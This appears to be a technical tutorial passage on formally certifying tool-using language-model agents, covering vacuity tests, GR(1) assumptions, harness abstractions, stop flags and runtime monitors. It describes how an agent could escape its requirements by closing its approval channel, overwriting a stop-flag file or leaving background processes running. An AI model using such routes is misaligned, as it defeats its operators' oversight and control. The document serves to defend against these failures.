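Grouping by status gives the same abstraction for both versions. It satisfies AG(command ⇒ AX off), which correctly certifies the requirement for both agents, and it fails AG ¬command, as the path W C O O … shows. However, the second agent satisfies the requirement only vacuously, and as with the original and repaired agents, the shared abstraction cannot distinguish the two.

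A finer abstraction that puts m in a group of its own satisfies AG ¬command for the second version, which proves that this version passes vacuously. In general, a coarser abstraction has more extra behavior and so hides more vacuous passes.

To show that the first agent's pass is meaningful, we need must steps or one real run. A must step from {w2, w1} to {c} is enough, and so is a short test in which someone starts the agent, sends a command from the console and finds both the command and the shutdown in the log. A single test can prove EF command because it requires only one run that reaches a command. Tests usually prove very little about an agent because a "never" requirement covers every run. Testing is especially convenient for agents built on language models, which are hard to model but easy to run.

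The test has to use the same configuration and route as real commands. A test script that calls the shutdown function directly would succeed on the second agent even though its console doesn't accept commands.

A single test also covers only one situation. In the first version, no command can arrive in r because the console is on the user's own machine. The requirement AG(command ⇒ AX off) therefore isn't vacuous for the agent as a whole, but it gives no protection on the remote host, where the user needs it most. The verifier needs a witness for each situation the requirement is meant to cover.

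### Assumptions about the environment

Some requirements can hold only if the system's environment behaves in a certain way. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a factory where a robot arm moves products between an oven, a drill and a press, and must keep finishing products of two types. No controller for the arm can guarantee this, because the factory may stop receiving raw products. If the designers add the assumption that raw products of both types keep arriving, a program can build a controller directly from the requirements, a process known as synthesis.

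The requirement then has the form "assumption ⇒ guarantee". Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, describe a widely used version called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1":

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) ⇒ (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Each p is something the environment must do again and again, such as deliver raw products, and each q is something the system must then do again and again. A specification can also give either side starting conditions and rules about single steps. Synthesis treats the specification as a game, which the system wins if it can make the formula true whatever the environment does.

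For arbitrary LTL formulas, this can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), the number of steps is proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states. Bloem and colleagues used the method for an IBM buffer and for a circuit that decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection.

Here the system can make the "if" part false by its own actions, whereas in the missing-command example it was false because of how the verifier built the model.

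### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

Suppose an agent drafts documents for a reviewer, publishes the ones the reviewer approves, and can close the channel through which approvals arrive.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| a | waiting for approval, channel open | a or b (reviewer's choice), m (if the agent closes the channel) |
| b | approved | p |
| p | published | a |
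| m | channel closed | m |

The specification is GF approved ⇒ GF published, which means that if approvals occur infinitely often, so do publications. An agent that leaves the channel open meets it, since p follows every visit to b. An agent that closes the channel at the first step also meets it. Its only run is a m m m …, on which no approval ever occurs, so it satisfies the formula without having to publish, and the formula does not distinguish it from the first agent.

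Synthesis programs do produce such systems. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze with a narrow middle passage. The first robot has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. A standard tool found a strategy in which the first robot parks forever on one of the second robot's corners or in the passage, so the second robot can no longer do what the specification assumes. The standard method blocked the second robot in all five mazes tested, which were of different sizes.

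The vacuity test catches the agent that closes its channel at once. Approvals don't keep coming on this agent's only run, so the specification is still true when "false" replaces GF published. But the test misses an agent that decides at every step whether to close the channel, because that agent's run a b p a b p … is an interesting witness. The agent can still close the channel at any step, after which it no longer has to keep publishing.

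### What the remedies forbid

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, reject adding an exception to the assumption for each trick because the tricks can be numerous and hard to find.

Another remedy is to prevent the trick by requiring the specification to be well-separated, which means that the system cannot force the environment to break the assumptions. The publishing agent's specification isn't well-separated, but it becomes so if only the operator can close the channel. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) examines 79 specifications and finds that a lack of well-separation is common. It also presents a tool that finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. Well-separation is a requirement that the agent cannot do something, so the verifier certifies it like any other such requirement.

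Separation isn't always available. Two robots that share a passage can block each other however carefully the specification is written. The remaining option is to forbid the strategy. Majumdar and colleagues require the system to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite beginning of a run, the environment can still act so that its assumptions hold. They note that for a single assumption GF p, this can be written as AG EF p.

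The same pattern covers several assumptions. If every reachable state has a path to p₁, a path to p₂ and so on, the environment can go to p₁, then to p₂, and start again after the last one. The resulting run meets all the assumptions.

For the publishing agent, the condition is AG EF approved. It fails for any agent that can reach m, including the one the vacuity test missed. Because it is a recoverability requirement, the verifier can certify it only by using must steps.

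Ehlers and colleagues ask for controllers that can always still reach a future in which both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. With GF assumptions, this is equivalent to asking that a correct controller can always still reach a future in which the assumptions hold, since it meets its guarantees on every run that meets the assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, build controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions, even where the specification would allow it.

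Non-conflicting controllers can be much larger. In the largest maze of Majumdar and colleagues, the blocking strategy has 397 states and took under a second to compute, while the non-conflicting one has 14,259 states and took 32 seconds. This comparison makes the standard method look more efficient than it is, because parking a robot takes few states.

Non-conflictingness assumes that the environment is as flexible as the model allows, a limit that Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge. If the second robot has to go back to recharge before it can reach the corner that is currently free, the first robot may still be blocking it. Similarly, a publishing agent that opens its channel for one minute each night satisfies AG EF approved, although no reviewer is awake to use the channel.

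### False and contradictory assumptions

A certificate for "assumption ⇒ guarantee" covers only the runs where the assumption is true. Suppose a verifier assumes that every tool call returns, and proves that the example agent finishes and never takes a forbidden action. If a call hangs in deployment, the certificate guarantees nothing about that run, not even that the agent avoids forbidden actions.

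D'Ippolito and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the safety goal outside the implication, so the system must meet it whatever happens. Only the requirements that something keeps happening depend on the assumptions. Similarly, a specifier should write G ¬forbidden ∧ (returns ⇒ F done), where "returns" is short for the assumption about tool calls. If a call hangs, the user may not get the result, but the system must still avoid anything forbidden.

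If a safety guarantee needs an assumption, a plain implication from the assumption to the guarantee could let an agent break the guarantee at step 3 and still meet the requirement by causing the assumption to fail at step 5. Ehlers and colleagues use a strict version of the implication, under which the agent may not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) sets a higher standard. A system should be correct, cooperate with the environment, meet its guarantees as well as it can when the assumptions fail, and keep trying even when it can't guarantee success. Traditional synthesis from LTL achieves only correctness. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) arranges several degrees of cooperation in a hierarchy, including levels at which the system can no longer enforce its guarantees.

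According to lecture notes from KTH, a university in Stockholm, specifiers should be especially wary of assuming that physical components start out in a certain condition or that requests arrive only at certain times. Software can monitor assumptions like these and raise an alarm when one is breached. It can do the same for the assumption that the reviewer eventually replies only if the specifier adds a deadline.

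Assumptions can also contradict each other. If no run of the system can meet all of them, the requirement holds whatever it guarantees. Replacing the guarantee with "false" tests for this. If the verifier can still prove the formula, no run meets all the assumptions. An abstraction can prove this because the formula is universal, but it can't prove that the assumptions are compatible. For an agent that works in episodes, a log of one episode in which all the assumptions held is enough to show that they are compatible.

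This test misses assumptions that conflict only in some situations. Ehlers and colleagues describe a robot that has to patrol through a door. The designers assume that the door keeps opening again and again, and that it never opens while the robot stands just inside it. Both assumptions are reasonable, and they are compatible as long as the robot moves around. But if the robot stops just inside the closed door, they contradict each other, and the robot no longer has any obligation to patrol. Similarly, if an agent's requirements assume that its reviewer answers every request the same day and never answers on Sundays, the agent could escape them by sending one request on a Sunday. Checking for non-conflictingness catches both cases, because it covers every reachable state.

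### How extra assumptions weaken a certificate

If A ⇒ G is true, then (A ∧ B) ⇒ G is true for any B. Adding an assumption therefore never invalidates a proof, but it can leave fewer runs on which the guarantee applies. When a verifier raises a false alarm, it is tempting to add an assumption that excludes it, because this is quicker than refining the abstraction. Refining the abstraction removes the alarm and keeps the certificate as strong as it was, while adding the assumption weakens it. In the extreme case, one can assume G itself, and the proof always succeeds.

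The vacuity test also applies to assumptions. If the proof still succeeds when "true" replaces one of them, that assumption is unnecessary, and the verifier can delete it to get a stronger certificate without any further proof.

A specification can be vacuous even before anyone has built a system. In the pair G ¬sent and G(sent ⇒ X report), for example, the second formula adds nothing because the first already rules out sent. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies how to detect this from the formulas alone, and finds that it is no harder than other simple checks on a specification. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that redundant parts are common in published GR(1) specifications and that deleting them can make synthesis much faster. A specifier should still keep rules like the second formula, which state what must happen after a breach.

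### Tests for a requirement that has passed

The verifier should repeat these tests after every change to the requirement, the model or the agent's configuration. For example, if someone turns off the console, the original check still passes, but now only vacuously.

| Test | What a bad result means | What an over-approximation can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Put "false" in place of the "then" part | If the formula is still true, the triggering event never happens | It can prove that the event never happens, but not that it can happen |
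| Put "true" in place of the triggering event | If the formula is still true, the pass is no evidence of a response to the event | It can prove that the formula is still true |
| Trigger the event in the deployed configuration, once in each situation that matters | If the event doesn't get through, the requirement gives no protection there | Nothing; this takes real runs or must steps |
| Remove the assumptions one at a time | If the proof still succeeds, the assumption is unnecessary | It can certify the stronger requirement |
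| Keep the assumptions and put "false" in place of the guarantee | If the formula is still true, no run meets all the assumptions | It can prove a contradiction, but not compatibility |
| Check whether the agent can force an assumption to fail | If it can, it can escape the guarantee | It can prove that the agent has no such power, if the model includes all the agent's moves and only replies that the others really have |
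| Check AG EF p for each assumption GF p | If it is false, the agent can reach a state where the assumption can no longer come true | Nothing without must steps |
| Find out what makes each remaining assumption true in deployment, and log its failures | If nothing does, the certificate may not apply to the deployed agent | Nothing; the answer lies outside the model |

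## Certifying a tool-using language-model agent, requirement by requirement

Most current agents have two parts. A language model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply, which may propose a tool call such as a payment or a database query. An ordinary program around it, often called a harness, reads the reply, carries out the call or refuses it, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. Nobody can list everything the model might write, but engineers wrote the program and can check it like any other software.

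As an example, take an agent that handles customers' requests and can pay bills, but only after a human reviewer approves the payment.

### Letting the language model write anything

The standard sound abstraction keeps only the program's control states, the points the program can be at. It drops the conversation, the tool results and everything inside the language model. Wherever the program asks the model for a reply, the abstraction has a step for each way the program can react, so it covers anything the model might write. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) bases a soundness theorem on the same assumption, that the model is a "completely arbitrary" function. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) treats more inputs this way, combining the model's replies, random numbers, people's decisions, clock readings and the order in which proposals arrive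 into one sequence of answers from outside.

For the example agent, we follow one payment x, with a fixed amount, recipient and reference number, and treat all other payments as ordinary tool calls. Since x can be any payment, a single check covers every payment.

| State | What the program is doing | Labels | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | waiting for a request | – | i, m, o |
| m | asking the language model what to do | asked | m, q, a, d, o |
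| q | waiting for the reviewer to decide on x | – | q, m, n, o |
| n | asking the language model, with approval of x on record | asked, approved | n, p, a, d, o |
| p | paying x | paid | m, o |
| a | sending an answer | answered | i, o |
| d | passing on the language model's refusal | answered, declined | i, o |
| o | off | off | o |

The agent starts in i, and the program deletes the approval once it has paid x or closed the request. If the language model proposes another tool call or writes gibberish, the program handles it and asks again, which is the loop at m. The same loop covers a call to the language model that never returns. Instructions planted in a web page can change what the language model writes but not how the program reacts, so the abstraction covers prompt injection without a separate case.

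### Six requirements on one sheet

| Requirement | Formula or condition | Form | Result on the abstraction | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment without approval | A((¬paid) W approved) | safety | true | yes |
| Every request gets an answer, unless somebody switches the agent off | AG(asked ⇒ AF (answered ∨ off)) | liveness | false | no |
| It is always possible to stop the agent | AG EF off | recoverability | true | not without must steps |
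| The operator alone can always stop it | AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | strategic ability | none, since the table doesn't record who chooses each step | no |
| Outgoing messages don't depend on private data | any two runs with the same public inputs send the same messages | hyperproperty | false, once the states record the messages | no |
| The agent may always decline | AG(asked ⇒ EX declined) | mixed, with an existential part | true | not without must steps |

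### Payments and answers

The program enters p only from n, and it enters n only from q, when the reviewer approves. The language model picks among the steps the program offers, and in m the program doesn't offer p. The proof is therefore the same whether the model is careful, broken or following an attacker's instructions.

The proof relies on two facts about the program. The program must compare the proposed call with what the reviewer saw, including the amount and the recipient. Otherwise n→p would also cover payments that nobody approved. The agent must also have no other route to the bank. If it has a shell tool that can read the file with the bank key, the real agent has a step from m to p that is missing from the table.

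*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that nobody can decide, certify or enforce an agent's safety after the fact, because a language model with external memory can carry out any computation. The warning is fair for an agent with a shell, since no verifier can work out in general whether a script will reach the bank. The abstraction therefore has to count every script as a possible payment. But the payment certificate only requires scripts to run somewhere without the key, so it doesn't depend on predicting what they will do.

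The requirement about answers fails because of the run i m m m …, on which the language model keeps proposing tool calls. A limit on the number of calls, with time limits on each call and on the reviewer, excludes this run. If the program also sends a fixed apology when the calls run out, and the apology counts as an answer, the requirement becomes certifiable.

Customers would rather have the bill paid than get an apology, and no abstraction of this kind can certify that. One reply that an arbitrary language model can give is an empty one, so the abstraction includes the run on which every reply is empty. On that run the program never receives a proposal, and nothing that needs a proposal ever happens. "The bill eventually gets paid" is therefore false of the abstraction, whatever limits or checks the program adds. ∎

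Nothing in the program guarantees that the language model will eventually propose the payment, so a verifier could only assume it. The developers can remove the need for this assumption by having the program, rather than the language model, send each due bill to the reviewer and pay it on approval. Completion then depends only on the reviewer and the bank.

### Stopping the agent

Every control state has a step to o, but these are only may steps. They become must steps if the program checks a stop flag after every reply and whenever a time limit expires.

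The weak point is the label "off". If the agent can start a background process or rent a server, state o may count as off only if those have stopped too, and the program can stop only what it has a record of and access to.

To certify that the operator can stop the agent without anyone's help, the verifier has to specify who controls each step. The operator chooses whether to set the flag, and the other parties, including the language model, the reviewer and the customer, make all other choices. The requirement then holds if the program reads the flag within a bounded time, nobody but the operator can clear it, and stopping doesn't wait for anyone's reply.

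An agent with a file tool could break the second condition by overwriting the file that contains the flag. *L3M* (2026), a harness built on the proof assistant Lean, addresses this kind of problem by allowing only humans, the harness itself and agents with a permission called "wild" to write to its settings and ledger.

### Private data and refusals

The control states don't record the text of messages. If we add it, an arbitrary language model can send different messages on two runs with the same public inputs, so the comparison fails. The abstraction would satisfy the weaker requirement of generalized noninterference, but that wouldn't certify the real agent, as with the agent that posts its user's password.

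One repair is to replace the comparison with a stricter rule about single runs, which forbids the agent from sending anything to outsiders after it has read private data. This rule is a safety requirement, and one extra yes-or-no fact in the control states is enough to certify it. It protects the data if the language model's replies depend only on the text it receives and on chance, because the agent then sends all its messages to outsiders before it reads the data, so they can't depend on them. But the rule also stops an agent that looked up a customer's address from writing to anybody else.

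*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a less restrictive repair. The agent writes its actions as code in a version of the Scala programming language, and the compiler rejects any code that could leak data from a computation marked as pure. This lets the agent work on private data inside such a computation. On customer-service and programming tasks, agents' performance did not drop significantly. LLMbda's labels are another option.

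The abstraction has the refusal steps m→d and n→d, but a must step would require that the real language model could write a refusal after every possible conversation. If the model always picks the most likely next word, which is a common setting, it has essentially one reply to each conversation, and that reply may not be a refusal.

The developers can certify that the program accepts any refusal it gets from the language model. If "refusal" marks the states in which a refusal has just arrived, the requirement is AG(refusal ⇒ AX declined), which is universal. This would hold vacuously if the model never refused, so someone also has to get the deployed agent to refuse at least once.

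### What a monitor can enforce

Many developers add a monitor to an existing agent instead of verifying its program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what this can achieve. The monitor sees each step just before it happens and can end the run, but it knows nothing about other runs or about the future. Three consequences follow:

- It judges every run by itself, so it can't enforce a requirement that compares runs.
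- It has to reject any beginning that would be unacceptable if the run ended there, even if a later step might have put things right. Once it has rejected a beginning, it has rejected every continuation too.
- Whenever it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Every rejected run therefore has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property. A monitor that can only watch one run and stop it enforces only safety properties.

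In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller may still stop without providing it. Likewise, a monitor on the example agent can block an unapproved payment but can't make the agent answer a request.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, because it can stop an agent but can't stop time from passing. If the agent must answer within 60 seconds, stopping it at second 59 doesn't prevent a violation. A monitor can enforce a limit of 60 steps, since a stopped agent takes no more steps. OpenAI's 35-second limit on halting output differs from the 60-second deadline because it requires the system to stop.

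Schneider also points out that two monitors used together enforce both rules, because removing more runs never breaks a safety property. Removing runs can break other requirements on the sheet, though. For example, a content filter that blocks messages containing "I can't" might remove the agent's only way to decline.

Gates in current agents usually refuse a call and let the language model try again. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that such a gate can prevent a wrong action but can't force a right one. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce all safety properties and some others. The apology at the call limit is one such action, but the program can insert only what it can produce without the language model.

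All of this assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the agent can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the agent. The theorem in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), for example, states that every reachable state is safe, "assuming the reference monitor maintains complete physical mediation".

### Evidence from current systems

The review of 38 studies by Dantas and colleagues identifies writing the specification as the bottleneck. On the *Planetarium* benchmark (2024), only 24.8% of GPT-4o's translations into a planning language had the right meaning, but 94.4% looked valid, so most of the errors would have passed a syntax check. The best model with extra training on the task got 34.2% right. These figures are dated and cover descriptions of toy planning problems such as stacking blocks, so they are weak evidence of how well a current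 model would translate "no payment without approval".

A more recent system is Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Developers write rules such as "authenticate before accessing data". Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the run so far, with that call added, could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. If the solver can't confirm this, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in 100% of the ordinary tasks. The table shows what happened to utility, the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

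| Agent | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

On the airline tasks, both agents followed every rule and still failed more than half the time. This is consistent with the theorems, which cover each call that Agent-C lets through and each run that ends in a state marked "safe", but allow a run to end in an error state or go on forever. The solver checks whether some continuation would satisfy the rules, which is the test for the closure of a property. So for a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C enforces only the safety part while the agent is running.

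Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into rules. A small open model scored the same with these rules as with the hand-written ones, 100% on following the rules and 42.1% on utility. This is encouraging, but the policy was already a list of explicit rules, and equal scores don't prove that the whole translation is correct.

Blocking helped completion much less in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,970 episodes on the same kind of customer-service tasks. The gate blocked up to 94% of the calls that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues list the study under the claim that enforcement reduces safe completion, but its numbers don't support that claim. Agents completed 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely without a gate and 0% to 4.7% with the gate that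 had access to the rules, and the rate didn't fall for any combination of model and domain. The agents were small open models that rarely finished a task safely even without a gate, and the gate was itself a language model. The study is evidence that blocking isn't enough for safe completion, but not that blocking prevents it.

*AgentVerify* (2026), an early preprint, also lets the language model write anything, but its evaluation is limited. It checks recorded runs from 15 synthetic scenarios, which can't show how the agent behaves in other runs. Its accuracy was 86.7%, against 80% for a simpler method, a difference of one in 15. Checking a formula on a recorded run is an exact calculation, so the errors probably come from the formulas or from how the system labels events. One formula requires a human to confirm a critical action within k steps after it, which is too late if the label marks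 the action itself and not a proposal.

Dantas and colleagues rate AgentVerify's risk of bias as high. They give seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest grade of certainty, "Very Low", meaning that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The seven include the figures on translation and safe completion, and the claim that enforcement can achieve 100% conformance. The other two get "Moderate". The grades apply to measurements. More studies wouldn't make a theorem such as Agent-C's more certain, but they could show how often its assumptions hold in practice. The review also has gaps. When its reviewers repeated their search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies again, along with ten earlier ones that the first search had missed.

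### Questions to ask when somebody calls an agent "formally verified"

1. What is the exact formula, and who compared it with the rule in plain language? "Every critical action gets human confirmation" can mean before the action or after it.
2. Does the proof cover every run, or did somebody check a sample? In Werner's interview, Byron Cook says that Amazon's automated reasoning checks verify accuracy "by up to 99%". That is a success rate, and a proof about an agent's runs has no such percentage.
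3. What does the proof assume about the language model? If it assumes nothing, the proof survives a change of model. If it assumes that the model behaves as it did in testing, a new version or a determined attacker can invalidate it.
4. Which tools can act without passing through the verified program? Shells, browsers and plugins are the first places to look.
5. What else has to work correctly? *L3M* lists the Lean kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several other programs and the model provider's interface. It also says plainly that it has no safety theorem for a whole session.
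6. If the claim is that somebody "can" do something, such as stop the agent, what shows that the step exists in the real system and who controls it?
7. What can a user switch off? By default, a human using L3M reviews every call that is neither reversible nor limited by a token, but one setting turns off all review. The harness enforces whatever the human chose, even if it was a bad choice.
8. How many tasks does the agent complete with the verified rules in force?
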